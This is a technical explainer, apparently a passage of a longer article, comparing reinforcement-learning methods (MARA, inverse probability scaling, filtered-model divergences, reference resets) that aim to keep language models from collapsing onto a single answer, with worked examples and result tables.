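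### Did the one-or-two runs match their optimum?

With MARA's changed reward, many of the one-or-two runs with Qwen2.5-3B produced a nearly even split between the two numbers, while all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward settled on a single number. GX-Chen and colleagues let the model reason before answering, rewarded only correctly formatted answers, and trained for about 500 steps at several values of $\beta$, with several random seeds for each. Across checkpoints from throughout training, MARA matched ordinary training on correctness and produced more variety, under both directions of KL.

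On the project page for this work, GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as the natural result of correctly matching the optimal distribution. The one-or-two task is a good test of that description. Its two answers earn the same reward, so at every $\beta$ the optimum should give 1 and 2 the same odds as the reference does. If the reference produced 1 nine times in ten, a policy that matched its optimum would still produce 2 about once in ten. A run that produces only 1 has matched its optimum only if the reference almost never produced 2.

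GX-Chen and colleagues report that the base model was more likely to answer 1 than 2, but they do not give the reference odds. They also report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which implies that the others settled on 2. If 1 is also the more likely answer among correctly formatted outputs, those other runs ended on the answer that their own optimum makes less likely. Matching the target cannot explain this, but chance can, if 2 happened to come up more often in the early samples and then gained the usual advantage of the more common answer.

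Either explanation could account for the runs that settled on 1. Starting from a reference with an even split would distinguish between them, because the ordinary optimum would also be even and any collapse would have to come from training. MARA's success doesn't show which explanation is correct, because its reward changes the optimum and also favours the rarer answer from the first step, when an ordinary KL penalty has no effect.

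### Chat answers and molecules

The chat experiment is closer to ordinary use. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English conversations with a learned reward. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward of the others. They then sampled ten answers per prompt, using prompts designed to have many good responses, and scored the answers with a different reward model. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many of the ten answers were distinct in substance.

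| Model | Held-out reward | Variety of word sequences | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead could easily be due to chance. The forward-KL version's lead of 0.74 over RLOO is about twice the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two estimates as independent. Embedding distance fell in every trained model, including both MARA models, while the variety of word sequences rose. We would expect some of this from a method that rewards unlikely strings regardless of their meaning. The gains in held-out reward suggest that the extra variety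 did not come from worse answers.

GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models that generate molecules as strings of characters. They rewarded each molecule for its predicted binding to a target protein, its resemblance to known drugs and whether a program could find a way to synthesise it. They let each method evaluate 10,000 molecules and counted how many different ones passed a reward threshold. In the main results, MARA found about 4% more at a threshold of 0.80 and 11–12% more at 0.85.

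These gains depend on the settings. The headline results use one value of sigma, which sets how strongly REINVENT weighs the reward against the original model. The appendix reports three values for each of four tests, and MARA found more molecules in nine of the twelve comparisons. In the hardest test, which allowed only one type of chemical reaction, unmodified REINVENT at a different sigma found 1,488 molecules, more than MARA found at any sigma. MARA did not consistently increase the number of structurally different groups the molecules covered. The experiment supports a modest gain in the number of good molecules and little change in how different they are.

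### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling to offset the larger updates that common outcomes receive. The method divides the reward for an outcome $o$ by the policy's current probability $p(o)$ of producing it. An outcome is whatever the reward depends on, such as a final answer, and many texts can lead to the same outcome.

Taken literally, the new objective is useless. The average of $r(o)/p(o)$ under the policy is just the sum of all the rewards, whatever the policy does. The method works because training treats $p(o)$ in the denominator as a fixed number and does not differentiate it. The logit of outcome $i$ then changes at the rate

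$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r(i) - p(i)\sum_k r(k).$$

This rate is zero when $p(i)$ equals the outcome's share of the total reward, so Sinha and colleagues conclude that the stationary policy produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. Training also converges to this policy when it can set each logit freely and follows the exact rate in small steps. The right-hand side is the gradient of $\sum_k r(k)\log p(k)$, which is concave in the logits. Maximising this sum is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy.

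On the prime-number prompt, if each string is its own outcome, the first update changes the logit of "13" by −0.6 and that of "19" by +0.6, in units of the learning rate. Ordinary policy gradient would have raised "13" by more than "19". If the developer instead defines the outcome as the number, "13" and "thirteen" share one outcome, and each of the three correct modes ends up with a third of the probability. MARA can do this only if someone first merges the strings.

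A reward-proportional target suits right-or-wrong rewards but can be a poor choice for graded ones. Suppose ten outcomes have a reward of 1 and a million have a reward of 0.01. The low-reward outcomes have 1,000 times as much reward in total, so the policy would produce a high-reward one about 0.1% of the time. The target also changes if a constant is added to every reward, even though this doesn't affect which policies maximise expected reward. If two outcomes have rewards of 1 and 0, for example, adding 10 to both changes the ratio of their target probabilities from 1:0 to 11:10. Rewards must also be non-negative. Sinha and colleagues allow a KL penalty alongside the scaling, which moves the result part of the way back towards the reference.

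### What a group of samples can estimate

In practice the policy's probability for an outcome is unknown, so IPS-GRPO, Sinha and colleagues' GRPO-based version, estimates it from the group of sampled answers. If seven of eight samples are "13" and one is "19", the scaled rewards are 8/7 for each "13" and 8 for "19". Subtracting the group's average of 2 gives advantages of −0.86 and +6. In a nearly collapsed policy, an ordinary KL penalty at $\beta = 0.001$ would have given "19" an advantage of about 0.0055, roughly a thousand times smaller.

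But if all eight samples are "13", their scaled rewards are equal and the update is zero. The method can restore a mode quickly, but only once that mode appears in a batch.

The method also works only if answers repeat. If each of eight correct proofs counts as a separate outcome, each has an estimated probability of one eighth, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same factor. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation then cancels that factor. The method therefore requires a rule for deciding which long answers count as the same outcome.

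Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on a grid where the policy starts at one corner and chooses where to stop. In two dimensions, the grid has four equally good regions surrounded by cells with lower rewards. GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, settled on one region. So did FlowRL, which also aims for a reward-proportional distribution. IPS-GRPO found all four regions, and its distance from the target distribution was about a ninth of that for the other two methods. In four dimensions, with 16 good regions, its distance was only about 29% smaller than theirs. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse on reasoning and molecule-generation tasks, with performance at least as good as the baselines.

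The grid is close to ideal for IPS-GRPO, because every outcome has a label and the evaluation measures distance from the exact distribution the method targets. GRPO does not target that distribution, so its distance from it partly reflects a difference in goals. GRPO's failure to cover four identical regions is stronger evidence.

### Aiming at the filtered model

Some developers may want to keep the reference's proportions among right answers, since a good proof should probably remain more likely than an eccentric one that also passes the checker. With right-or-wrong rewards, the filtered model keeps these proportions, and Dymetman asks whether training could target that model directly, without $\beta$.

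The usual direction of KL cannot be used for this. If $p_*$ is the filtered model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_*)$ is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer, because $p_*$ gives wrong answers zero probability. A policy that matches the filtered model almost perfectly but outputs "15" once in a trillion attempts therefore has infinite KL, while the policy that always outputs "13" has a KL of only 0.69. Every softmax policy gives wrong answers some probability, so they all have infinite KL and cannot be ranked by it.

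The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi)$, averages only over right answers and stays finite. If $\mu$ is the probability that the policy answers correctly and $\pi^+$ is the policy conditioned on being correct, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi) = \log\frac{1}{\mu} + \mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,\pi^+).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises any change in the proportions among right ones. On the prime-number prompt, the untrained reference scores 0.22, all of it from wrong answers. The policy that outputs "13" 99.6% of the time scores 2.24, nearly all of it from lost variety, so this objective ranks it well below the untrained reference.

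Minimising this divergence amounts to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues note that established methods such as STaR and RAFT, which fine-tune a model on its own high-reward answers, approximate this training. Using forward KL as a penalty on reward is different, and they prove that the gradient of the penalised objective does not, for general rewards, lead towards any fixed target in forward KL.

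Forward KL can accept too many wrong answers when the model cannot represent the target, as Dymetman's small experiment with three-token sequences showed. Kruszewski and colleagues (2026), whose work Dymetman co-authored and describes, use a family of divergences that lies between the two directions. In one standard form, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, minimising the divergence means maximising

$$\mu^{\alpha}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi^+(y)^{\alpha}\,p_*(y)^{1-\alpha}.$$

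The factor $\mu^\alpha$ rewards accuracy, and the sum measures how closely the policy's right answers match the filtered model's. The expression is finite for every policy. The divergence becomes the forward KL as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the unusable reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. On the prime-number prompt, the reference scores better than the policy that always says "13" when $\alpha$ is below about 0.76, and worse above that. Dymetman reports the same tendency in the analysis by Kruszewski and colleagues, where accuracy dominates as $\alpha$ nears 1.

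So the choice of $\alpha$ sets how much variety the developer will give up for accuracy when the model cannot have both, much as $\beta$ does in the usual objective. But lowering $\beta$ shrinks the penalty on collapse towards zero, whereas a fixed $\alpha$ below 1 keeps a penalty in place. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue that divergences other than reverse KL could help counter the fall in pass@k after RLVR, and that researchers had largely overlooked them.

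### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues address coverage collapse, in which a best response becomes extremely rare during training. They use a strong penalty and periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Each round changes the policy only slightly, which is easy to do reliably, and the changes accumulate over the rounds.

Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD) formalises this as a template that covers versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, as well as the squared-loss methods used to train the Kimi models. The Gibbs formula implies that $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ should equal the reward minus a constant, and the squared-loss methods fit the policy to that equation directly.

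Their standard for success is that the total number of samples and gradient steps should depend on how readily the base model produces a best response, and should not grow exponentially. Best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, meets a similar standard. If the base model's coverage is $C$, best-of-N misses a best response with probability at most $C/N$, so with a coverage of 6, 600 samples are enough to succeed at least 99% of the time.

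Huang and colleagues prove that APMD algorithms meet their standard for softmax linear policies, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features and training adjusts only the weights. This is more realistic than giving every output its own logit, but in a real language model the features also change during training. They attribute the gain in optimisation to the penalty and the resets. Clipping mainly limits the harm from noisy estimates when training reuses samples.

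The guarantee concerns coverage, which is the total probability of all the best responses, so a policy that always outputs "13" has perfect coverage. The earlier three-response example, with rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, shows how coverage and variety can diverge. The next table assumes $\beta = 1$ and an exact solution in each round.

| Rounds completed | Best response | Runner-up | Coverage (1 is ideal) |
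|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.738 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.320 | 0.680 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.023 | 1.02 |

Coverage improves in every round, without the early dip that ordinary gradient ascent causes. But the second-best response, which is nearly as good as the best, falls to 2% and keeps falling if training continues. A developer who wants both responses would need to stop at around 25 rounds, while coverage is still improving.

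If several responses tie for best, exact rounds keep their original proportions, but approximate rounds may change them. Resetting the reference then makes the change harder to reverse. Suppose the odds of "13" to "19" drift from 4:1 to 13:1 during one round. A fixed reference would keep pulling them back towards 4:1, but after a reset the penalty pulls them towards 13:1. Nothing else in the ordinary objective could restore the original balance among equally good answers.

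Evidence from large models is less direct. Huang and colleagues name ProRL (2025) and DeepSeek's training as examples of resets in practice, which shows that resets work in successful recipes but not how much they contribute. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* reports that a method that regularly updates its reference is up to six percentage points more accurate than DAPO on the AIME mathematics competitions. The method also corrects the KL gradient and limits the weights on reused samples, so the gain may come from any of these changes, and higher accuracy would not show greater variety.

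### What each method needs to know in advance

The last table compares the targets on the prime-number prompt, with a small $\beta$ wherever a method uses one.

| Method | What the developer must supply | Target for "13", "thirteen", "17", "19", "15" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | $\beta$ | 0.5, 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, nearly 0 |
| MARA with reverse KL | $\beta$ and a threshold for "good" | 0.25 for each right answer, nearly 0 for "15" |
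| Inverse probability scaling | non-negative rewards and a rule for when two answers are the same | a third for each right number, 0 for "15" |
| Divergence from the filtered model | a right-or-wrong checker and $\alpha$ | 0.5, 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0 |
| Reference resets, solved exactly | $\beta$ and a schedule | 0.5, 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, nearly 0 |

Only inverse probability scaling balances the modes here, and it can do so only because someone has specified that "13" and "thirteen" are the same number. For essays or proofs, deciding which answers are equivalent would need a judge of meaning. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Tianjian Li and colleagues that uses a trained classifier as the judge and adjusts the reward according to how different the answers are. GX-Chen and colleagues present MARA's independence from any such judge as an advantage. Doing without one does save computation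 and keep the method simple, but it also means MARA cannot distinguish a new method from a new wording. With a judge, however, a policy can earn a reward for diversity through superficial changes that the judge misclassifies as real ones.

Training towards the filtered model does not require defining a mode. It keeps the reference's proportions among right answers, and therefore among any modes they contain, including ones nobody has identified. But it also preserves any narrowing from earlier fine-tuning. Restoring a method that fine-tuning made rare requires either a reference from before the fine-tuning or a way to recognise the method when it appears.
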